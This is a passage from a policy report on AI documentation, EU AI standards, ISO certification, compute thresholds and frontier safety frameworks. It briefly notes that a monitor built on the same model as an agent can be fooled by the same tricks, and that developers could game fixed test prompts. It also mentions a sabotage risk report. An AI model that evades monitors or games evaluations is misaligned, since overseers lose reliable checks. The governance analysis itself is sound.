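However, leading developers have gone far beyond the original format. They now publish *system cards*, which cover a model's safeguards and dangerous abilities as well as its ordinary performance. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7 is at least a hundred times as long as Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Abraham and Bucknall describe it as more than 200 pages long, with comparisons to earlier Opus models and a statement that Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released version.

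For some results on dangerous capabilities, though, Anthropic reported the highest score among several internal versions of the model, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst the model could do if someone got around its protections, but customers can't assume that every number in the card describes the product on sale.

Developers could expand the card this much because it was only a set of headings. They had no old machines to replace and needed nobody's permission, so switching costs can't have held them back. But Mitchell and colleagues wanted buyers to be able to compare cards, and expansion makes that harder. A hospital choosing between two models will struggle to compare a 200-page card with a 40-page one, especially if the developers ran different tests.

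### Alternatives and what they cost

A *machine-readable record* is a file that software can update and check. For the customer-service agent, it might list the exact model version, the system prompt, the filters, the tools the agent can use and the date of the last safety test. When the company added refunds in March, the record would change the same day, and a customer's software could flag that the last test was older than the refund tool. Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the type of change:

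- If the model gains a dangerous ability, or its abilities or refusals shift a lot, the developer repeats the full evaluation.
- If its answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift, the developer updates the documentation.
- If the developer changes a component such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool, it logs and discloses the change.

Much of this is technically possible now. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, already gives each version a hash and keeps old versions available. Recording the changes should take few resources, but a detailed log of filter changes could help attackers, and companies may regard their system prompts as trade secrets. A dishonest host could also display one hash and run a different model, so an independent inspector would sometimes have to check the servers. The record would not show whether the refund tool was a good idea. Developers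 could also learn to keep answers to the fixed prompts stable while answers to other prompts changed.

*Reproducible evaluations* go further by letting an outsider repeat the developer's tests. The developer has to publish the questions, settings and scoring method, and keep the tested version available. Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish results with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. Repeating a test can also take more runs than expected. Suppose a card reports harmful answers in 10 of 500 test conversations, and an outsider who repeats the test a month later counts 18. The gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. If each test had 5,000 conversations and the counts were 100 and 180, the gap would be almost five standard errors, which is strong evidence of a change. But if an agent works for hours on each task, 5,000 runs may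 cost more than an outside researcher can afford.

Developers may train on published test questions, deliberately or not, and Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed overlap between training and test data. Questions about making weapons are too dangerous to publish. Abraham and Bucknall also judged that six of the nine companies had contract terms that restricted, or could plausibly restrict, outside testing, and they recommend a legal safe harbour for good-faith research. For sensitive tests, a trusted evaluator with private questions is probably the best substitute, although the public then has to rely on the evaluator.

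A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. A model card can list facts without drawing a conclusion from them, but the author of a safety case has to state a conclusion and show how the evidence supports it. A case for the customer-service agent might claim that it is safe to let the agent approve refunds of up to €100, for three reasons:

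- It cannot pay out more, because the payment system rejects larger amounts. The evidence is a test of the payment system.
- It rarely approves an improper refund. The evidence is a set of trial conversations, including some with people trying to cheat.
- A second program catches most of the improper refunds that it does approve. The evidence is a test with planted mistakes.

If the company replaces the model, it has to repeat the trial conversations, but the test of the payment system still holds. The structure also exposes weak assumptions. Suppose the agent approves one improper refund in 1,000, and the second program catches 95 percent of the planted mistakes. The company can conclude that one in 20,000 gets through only if the agent's real mistakes are as easy to catch as the planted ones. If both programs use the same model, the same tricks may fool both, and the true figure could be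 close to one in 1,000.

Safety cases take experts a lot of time to write and to challenge, and each new use needs its own argument. They can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. In his official review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer that writes its own safety case to support a planned launch will also be tempted to assume that its system is safe.

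### How easily the forms can change

The evidence for lock-in is weak so far. Mitchell and colleagues' proposal had rivals, including IBM's "factsheets", but these were also documents that developers wrote about their own products, so adopting one of them instead might not have changed much. Nobody has shown that any of the three alternatives reduces harm more than a good system card does, and a developer can add any of them without giving up its card. Customers and regulators still depend on what developers choose to reveal, and a new format would change that only if it gave outsiders access.

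European law also allows documentation formats to change. The Commission can amend all three annexes without a new Act, and a developer that prefers another method to the Code can ask the Commission to assess it. The word "datasheets" in Annex IV probably won't tie developers to one format, since the Annex doesn't prescribe a layout.

Stronger reinforcement may come from *Article 11*, which requires the Commission to create a simplified version of the Annex IV file for smaller companies. Companies that want to simplify their file must use this form, and the official assessors must accept it. That guarantee will give consultants and software vendors good reason to build their products around the form. If it leaves out test results, as the Model Documentation Form does, many small developers may never organise that information, and would have to start collecting it if the Commission later added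 a field for it. Blankvoort and colleagues expect the first training summaries to influence later ones in a similar way, so they contacted the developers early. Only the makers of Apertus had replied when the paper was written.

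## European AI standards and management-system certification

If a small company uses the Commission's simplified form for its technical file, the official assessors must accept the format. The AI Act gives a much more valuable assurance to companies of any size that follow a *harmonised standard*, which is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. If the standard covers one of the Act's requirements, a company that follows it is presumed to meet that requirement. This *presumption of conformity* works much like a safe harbour and will give the methods in these standards a legal advantage over any alternatives.

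### From request to presumption

The EU has made product law in this way since 1985. Legislators set general requirements, and private standards bodies work out the technical details. The European Commission described the process in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more of three recognised standards bodies. For the AI Act it chose two of them, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN.
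2. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the text. The national bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend and give advice, but they don't vote or write the standard.
3. Anyone can comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

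Member states and the European Parliament can still object after that, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. If the committee's work is inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", though it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A vendor of hiring software can use its own methods, but it then has to show that they meet the Act's requirements. If it follows a cited standard, a regulator who doubts the result has to show what is wrong with it. Developers of certain biometric systems have a further incentive under the Act, because they may assess their own systems if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards and must otherwise pay an outside assessor.

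Suppose the test in a standard costs a vendor €40,000, and a better test costs the same to run but requires another €30,000 of expert and legal work to justify. The vendor will switch to the better test only if it expects to gain more than €30,000 by doing so, and most of the benefit may go to job applicants instead. The standard test has this €30,000 advantage before anybody adopts it, whereas a lead in Arthur's model comes from earlier adoption.

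### More than three years to the first standard

The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act became law. The standards bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Legislators then postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the rules for uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

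The first standard to be approved was EN 18286, on quality management. In the public enquiry that closed in January 2026, the draft failed to win enough support, both by number of countries and by population. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported 1,288 comments and a five-day meeting in London to deal with the disputed ones. The Commission announced the citation of the final version on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

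The others were still in development that month. The letters "prEN" mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft with the Commission, February 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft with the Commission, February 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft about to go to the Commission, February 2026 |
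| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | Committee aimed to send a draft to the Commission by June 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft published in November 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development |

The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, whose developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice instead.

### A standard for running a company

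EN 18286 sets out how a company should organise its work on AI systems. The public enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), would require a company to write a strategy for complying with the Act, give people defined responsibilities, make sure they are competent, control its documents, review these arrangements at planned intervals and correct problems. The company must write its quality-management documentation for auditors, and the same documentation must apply to all the AI systems it covers. Some details probably changed after the failed vote.

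Suppose two vendors of hiring software follow these rules. The first tests its program on 20,000 matched pairs of CVs, and the second uses 200. A bias that changes the result for one applicant in a hundred would appear about 200 times in the first test but about twice in the second, which is too few to distinguish from chance. Both vendors could still have a written test procedure, a responsible manager and complete records. The standards on accuracy, data and bias will have to establish whether 200 pairs are enough, but none of them is finished.

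The presumption of conformity covers only Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, and a few related duties such as monitoring a system after sale. It does not cover accuracy, human oversight or the quality of training data. A vendor therefore can't use EN 18286 to show that its program is fair, although a buyer who sees "harmonised standard" in a brochure may assume the standard covers fairness. Website visitors made a similar mistake with TRUSTe's privacy seals.

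Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, has acknowledged that standards bodies' preference for processes "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". The Commission's checklist for assessing standards favours requirements on a product's design and properties over requirements on a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits that criterion badly, but a standard for Article 17 could hardly avoid this, because the article is about how a company is organised. Experts probably also find it easier to agree that a company needs a test procedure than to agree on a passing score.

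Process rules help avoid lock-in because they go out of date slowly. A duty to review test methods every year makes as much sense for an AI agent as for a program that ranks CVs, whereas a duty to run a particular test may not. The draft also requires top management to assign someone to follow the technical state of the art where certain processes in the draft depend on it. For the Act's other requirements, a company may choose harmonised standards, other standards or its own solution.

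A company that relies on a cited standard only has to record which requirements the standard covers, while one that relies on its own solution must justify it and provide objective evidence that it meets each requirement. Requiring this evidence is a reasonable precaution, since a vendor could otherwise invent an easy test and call it equivalent. But it also means that the inventor of a better method has to persuade each customer to take on extra paperwork until the committee adopts the method.

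### ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which let companies seek a certificate for AI governance without waiting for the EU. It is a *management-system standard*, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes and sets no level of performance for its products. A company following it adopts an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, and considers a list of 38 controls, giving reasons for any it leaves out. It then audits itself and makes improvements.

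ISO leaves certification to private firms such as BSI, Schellman and the German TÜV companies, which usually work under the supervision of a national accreditation body. The certifier first reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and checks samples of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. The company chooses and pays the certifier, and decides which of its products and departments the certificate covers.

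Large technology companies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 quickly. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic followed in January 2025, both before the EU's standards missed their first deadline. ISO did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, its specific requirements for certifiers, until July 2025. The early certificates show that a market had formed almost two years before the EU cited any standards, though they don't show how common certification has become among smaller companies.

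Some members of JTC 21 wanted ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the EU's quality management standard as well. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an anonymous committee member who described a big push for this from large American technology companies. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The committee eventually agreed to go through the ISO text line by line, keeping what suited the Act and changing the rest.

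The Commission had also examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, mainly because it defines "risk" differently from the Act. In ISO's definition, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation, which can include missed opportunities, while the Act is concerned with the probability and severity of harm to people. For example, a hiring program might wrongly reject some disabled applicants but save its owner a lot of money. A company thinking about organisational risk might compare the savings with the likely cost of lawsuits. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them sues. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess effects on individuals and society, but it gives them more freedom than the Act in how they respond.

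EN 18286 still resembles ISO/IEC 42001, the standard it replaced. An annex to the 2025 draft matches most of the draft's chapters to ISO chapters, including those on planning, staff competence and internal review. Several clauses adapt the ISO text, and the one on recording failures to meet requirements is identical to it. The annex lists no ISO counterpart for the legal compliance strategy or for the chapter on events after release, such as changes to the system and serious incidents.

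A company with an ISO certificate can reuse its training records, document controls and internal audits, and add the parts about the law and harm to people. This reduces the cost of complying with the Act and gives companies and consultants a reason to keep ISO's structure in later versions. It is only mild evidence of lock-in, because the most important part, the meaning of risk, did change.

CEN and CENELEC have also been considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001 itself as a European standard, and the enquiry closed in February 2026. ETUC noted that nobody intends to harmonise it under the AI Act. If CEN and CENELEC adopt it, companies will be able to hold a certificate for a European AI management standard that gives them no presumption of conformity, which may cause confusion.

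### What security and quality audits have missed

Companies already buy ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, which are similar products for information security. ISO 27001 is also a management-system standard, and ISO gives all such standards the same basic structure, so a company with one certificate has done part of the work for the next. In a SOC 2 report, which is more common in the United States, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Corporate customers routinely ask for an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract, and they can easily add an AI certificate to the same questionnaire.

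These audits can make companies fix neglected problems, but some have missed serious ones. The Dutch company DigiNotar, which issued the digital certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity, had passed audits against a European specification for certificate issuers. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to create hundreds of false certificates, and someone used one of them to spy on Gmail users in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and found unpatched web servers, a weak administrator password and no antivirus software on the servers it examined. Equifax, an American credit bureau, held an ISO 27001 certificate when attackers stole data on about 147 million people in 2017. They got in through a flaw that had a fix available about two months earlier.

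The PIP breast implant case is a closer parallel to EN 18286, because a European assessor had approved the manufacturer's quality system under EU product law. PIP, a French company, secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its assessor, TÜV Rheinland, made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never tested the implants or examined the business records. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that assessors had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence of a problem. The EU's new medical device law, adopted the same year, made unannounced audits compulsory.

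These cases are famous because the audits failed, so they don't show how often audits fail. A determined fraudster can also deceive a careful auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) provides better evidence on the role of incentives, from a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally the plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

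If AI certificates turn out to be unreliable, regulators may get more from changing who chooses the auditor than from rewriting the standard. In the Indian pollution-audit experiment, the plants and the pollution limits were the same in both halves. However, measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI company's procedures, and Indian pollution auditors may be more compromised than European certifiers.

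### The draft bias standard

The draft standard on bias comes closer than EN 18286 to establishing a technical idea of safety. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes prEN 18283 as defining "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in the data developers use to build or test a system, and bias from design choices. The draft's legal effect may be indirect, because the standard on data quality refers to it as a way to meet the Act's rules on examining data for bias.

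The description includes bias that the developer and user did not want, according to their own specification of the system. This makes some sense, since a hiring program should treat qualified and unqualified applicants differently. But if an employer specified that the program should mark down anyone with a career break of more than a year, it would reject many mothers while following its specification. A standard that covered only departures from the specification would not address this problem, although discrimination law might.

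An earlier ISO document, ISO/IEC TR 24027 of 2021, explains several of the fairness metrics found in software toolkits, including demographic parity, equalised odds, and two metrics that each use half of equalised odds. *Equality of opportunity* compares only how often qualified people in each group are selected, and *predictive equality* compares only how often unqualified people are. The document is a technical report, so it does not require developers to use any of these metrics. If a harmonised standard required one of them, vendors would build it into their products, and it could become the European counterpart of the 0.8 threshold in the US four-fifths rule.

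Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, doubt that the committee can write a standard specific enough to help developers but flexible enough to suit the variety of AI systems and social values. They point out that researchers still disagree about what bias is and how to reduce it, and that the existing ISO documents avoid the hardest questions. Standards bodies could settle these questions themselves, but they arguably lack the legitimacy. They could also seek a consensus among people with conflicting interests, but Davis and Schmidt think this may be impossible.

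A vague standard might require "appropriate" fairness measures, which would let a vendor calculate twenty measures and report the best result. A prescriptive standard might require equal selection rates across groups in every application. That could be defensible for a school-place lottery but absurd for a program that refers patients for breast-cancer tests, since the disease is about a hundred times as common in women as in men.

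The standard could take a middle course by requiring a developer to choose its measures before testing, explain why they suit the use, report the uncertainty and test enough cases to detect a gap of a stated size. These requirements would not settle how large a gap is acceptable, but they would prevent the worst abuses of a vague standard and let a developer switch to a better measure without waiting for a new edition. Davis and Schmidt's objection is a warning about what could go wrong rather than a judgment of the November draft, which appeared after they wrote and can still change.

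### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who seemed to belong to the committee. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Big companies can also join through offices in several countries. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries expressed very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager.

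The European Commission cited a different result from the committee's own survey in spring 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. ETUC reported 146 responses from 195 eligible people and cautioned that they may not be fully representative. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. If consultants described themselves as independent in the survey, the comparable LinkedIn figure would be the 38 percent who worked directly for companies. Neither count measures influence, which depends more on who has time to write drafts.

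The membership matters for path dependence because early drafts tend to last. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can shape the draft from the start. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. Some of the early content also came from ISO. By late 2024, more than a third of the standards on JTC 21's list were highly similar to international ones, and a Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also the European committee's editor for that item.

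The European Commission (2025) replied to the group that far more experts on fundamental rights were taking part than in work on standards for other products. It later added that technical standards need technical expertise, much of which is in industry. An association for small businesses, not a large technology company, leads the working group on quality and risk management. The national votes are another check, and the failure of the first draft of EN 18286 suggests they are more than a formality.

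Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The Court of Justice had ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work in detail.

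In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work and check the results, but did not accept that it could run private organisations. It said it had no list of the experts' employers. It argued that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own advisers would exclude every company that makes AI systems. It also argued that the public has no overriding right to see drafts and minutes, because they are not yet law. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the Court had ruled only on finished standards, leaving open whether the public has a right to see minutes and participants.

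The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press them for more openness and made several suggestions. Her office titled its announcement *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

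The decision clears the Commission of administrative wrongdoing but does not establish that the committee is balanced or that its standards are good. Secrecy also makes standards harder to revise later. If the committee rejects a bias test in 2026 because it is too expensive, and the test becomes cheap in 2029, a reviser who can read the minutes will know to reconsider it. Outside researchers, who are perhaps the most likely to notice that the price has fallen, can't read them.

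### How easily the standards can change

So far, the EU has been willing to depart from a standard with an early lead. ISO/IEC 42001 had a published text, trained auditors and powerful supporters, but the Commission rejected it for Article 17. The committee also wrote its own risk management standard, which defines risk in terms of harm to people, but it developed the logging standard jointly with ISO, under ISO's lead. The committee seems to have insisted on its own text mainly where the international one conflicted with the Act.

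Some of the committee's documents also have an expiry date. CEN and CENELEC initially limit a *technical specification*, which is less formal than a full standard, to three years. The national bodies then have to extend it, turn it into a standard or let it lapse. One specification, on methods for reducing unwanted bias in programs that classify people or predict numbers, was adopted from ISO in 2024, so it comes up for a decision in 2027. Somebody will have to make a case for keeping it, whereas New York's impact ratio stays in force by default.

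Full European standards have no such limit. The standards bodies normally review them within five years, but a new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited it. If that takes about as long as it did for EN 18286, which was cited three years and five months after the request, it could be years before a better bias test gets equal legal treatment. A revision should be faster, since the committee would start with a text and an established procedure. The Commission could withdraw the old citation immediately, but companies would then lose their presumption with nothing to replace it, so the Commission would probably hesitate unless the old test were clearly harmful.

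It is too early to find lock-in here, because the high-risk duties have not begun and nobody has compared the European standards with a rival method. The delay has kept the unfinished standards easy to change, since few companies can have built products around them. They will become harder to change as December 2027 approaches and vendors start writing software for whichever drafts look final. The bias standard is therefore easiest to correct now, while it is still a draft, and any developer or researcher can comment during its public enquiry.

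## Compute thresholds and safety frameworks for the most capable models

Europe has no standards for general-purpose models yet, so the rules for the most capable ones depend on two other early choices. Legislators decide which developers have extra duties based on the amount of computation used to train their models. Those developers must write a *safety framework*, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

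### The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26

*Training compute* is the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Basic documentation duties start at 10^23, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold.

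Developers can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice as much work to calculate how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

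The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

This is almost four times the European threshold but well under half the American one. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California and New York don't count it as a frontier model.

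Legislators had good reasons to choose training compute as the measure. A developer can calculate it before training begins, so legal duties can start before the model exists. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and few start-ups can afford them. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but someone would have to test every model to determine which ones the law's testing requirements applied to.

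State lawmakers also copied the American figure. President Biden used 10^26 in an October 2023 order that required developers to report large training runs to the government. California legislators put it into SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California used the figure again in SB 53, and New York adopted it too.

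### What training compute leaves out

A model can also use computation after it is trained, by reasoning for longer or attempting a task many times. Suppose a model solves a hacking problem on 10 percent of its attempts and can check whether each one worked. If it makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. The 20 attempts use twenty times as much computation as one, but the model's training compute hasn't changed.

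A second problem is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose a model the size of Llama 3.1 writes 5 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. The training takes 9 × 10^23 operations. The EU also counts the computation used to generate training data, and generating these tokens adds about 4 × 10^24 operations, at two per parameter for each token. The total is about half the EU threshold, although the small model may have acquired much of the large one's ability.

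The original RAISE Act also covered distilled models if the computation cost more than $5 million, a figure reported in Mondaq's summary. But the final act follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That definition has no distillation clause, so New York seems to have given up the better rule to match California's.

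Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek nevertheless reported results comparable to those of leading American models at the time. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years.

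A fixed threshold can also become too strict. As computation gets cheaper, more models that nobody considers especially dangerous will cross the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and their developers will have to meet the full set of duties.

Regulators mostly have to rely on the compute figures that developers report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three campaign and research groups and two members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results.

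### Who can change the thresholds

The EU has the most flexible arrangement. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new Act, unless the Parliament or the member states object, and it must take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold, but it can correct individual mistakes without doing so.

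California's legislators considered a similar power but left it out of SB 53. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047 describes amendments that would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. The department's first recommendations are due by January 2027.

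New York changed part of its test before the law's effective date. The act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 identified large developers by a threshold of $100 million in spending on computation. Lawmakers had already agreed to replace this with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), though these powers may not extend to the 10^26 figure.

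The revenue test protects small companies from paperwork, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. In California, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has revenue of $50 million must publish a report on the model but isn't required to have a safety framework.

Developers could easily switch to another trigger, since they already know their compute, revenue and number of users. But a legislature has to act, and a state that departs from the common definition gives companies a second set of rules to follow. That may explain why New York gave up its own version. Nobody has shown that another measure would work better as a first filter, so path dependence is plausible here, but the evidence for lock-in is weak. The European approach of setting a simple number with a power to make exceptions seems better than searching for a perfect number.

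### From voluntary policies to legal duties

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea. OpenAI followed in December with a Preparedness Framework for rating models from "low" to "critical" in four areas. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind.

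Legislators then wrote parts of this practice into law. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies to developers of models with systemic risk who choose to sign it. SB 53 has applied since January 2026.

| | OpenAI's 2023 policy | Safety chapter of the EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomous AI | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control, plus others the developer identifies | Events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage |
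| Capability tests | OpenAI chooses | Must be state of the art; developer chooses most of them | Developer describes its own |
| Thresholds | Four levels | Developer defines measurable tiers | Developer defines its own |
| Reports | Scorecards | Framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office | Public framework, a report on each new model, risk summaries to the state |

Under each framework, a developer lists a few catastrophic risks, tests for capabilities that could lead to them, compares the results with thresholds and writes a report. Under the EU Code, it must also estimate when its models might exceed the highest risk tiers, as the IAPP noted when the final text appeared. New York has adopted much the same approach in a law that Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as closely tracking California's.

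This format mainly fixes which harms receive attention. A framework organised around catastrophes has an obvious place for bioweapons but not for a harm that builds up slowly across millions of users. The format fixes very little about the tests. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Brookings presents this as a way to build evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

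The EU also moved towards general principles. The law firm Paul, Weiss observed that the drafters had removed much of the detail on what a framework should contain, and suggested the Commission might be hoping that companies would reach a consensus themselves. Leaving out the detail reduces the risk of writing a poor test into law, but it means somebody else has to supply it.

### The Commitment 8 checklist

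One attempt to fill that gap appeared on 28 October 2026. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The Code requires developers to assign four responsibilities and describe them in their frameworks:

- *Risk oversight* means supervising how the company manages risk, and might go to a committee of the board.
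- *Risk ownership* means managing the risks of particular models, and might go to the head of research.
- *Support and monitoring* means helping the risk owners and checking their work, and might go to a chief risk officer.
- *Risk assurance* means giving the board an independent view of whether all this works, and might go to an internal auditor.

Commitment 8 requires developers to assign responsibilities, to give the people who hold them enough money, staff, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The publication analyses all three parts, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends priorities for each. But it provides a detailed checklist only for assigning responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification.

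An open-ended duty has acquired an official interpretation and a checklist within about fifteen months. The checklist is only recommended, so a developer can organise itself differently. But a lawyer who has to show that a company follows Commitment 8 will probably start with the checklist, and software vendors can easily turn it into a form. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin write in *GPAI Code of Practice* that signing the Code may bring rewards, such as fewer audits and easier information requests. This gives developers a reason to choose a reading of the Code that officials will recognise.

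An official can easily confirm that a company has a chief risk officer, but will find it harder to learn whether that officer could delay a profitable launch. If the part on responsibilities has a checklist and the parts on resources and culture don't, companies may put most of their effort into responsibilities.

The checklist should stay useful for fairly long, because somebody needs to be responsible for a model's risks whatever tests the company uses. A list of approved tests would be much more likely to go out of date. The Commission is being more prescriptive about high-risk systems. Uuk reports that the Commission is seeking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing these systems' effects on fundamental rights. Once the template is final, organisations required to do these assessments will have to use it, and the Commission plans to turn it into an automated tool.

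### When capability tests stop working

A threshold is useful only if a developer can tell whether a model has crossed it. This was easier to tell when models failed most of the tests. A model that can't complete the steps needed to make a weapon is probably safe in that respect, but if it completes all of them, the developer learns only that the test was too easy and has to look for other evidence.

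Anthropic's *risk reports*, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, are an example of this. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for requirements that Anthropic might later add to its RSP. They concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible".

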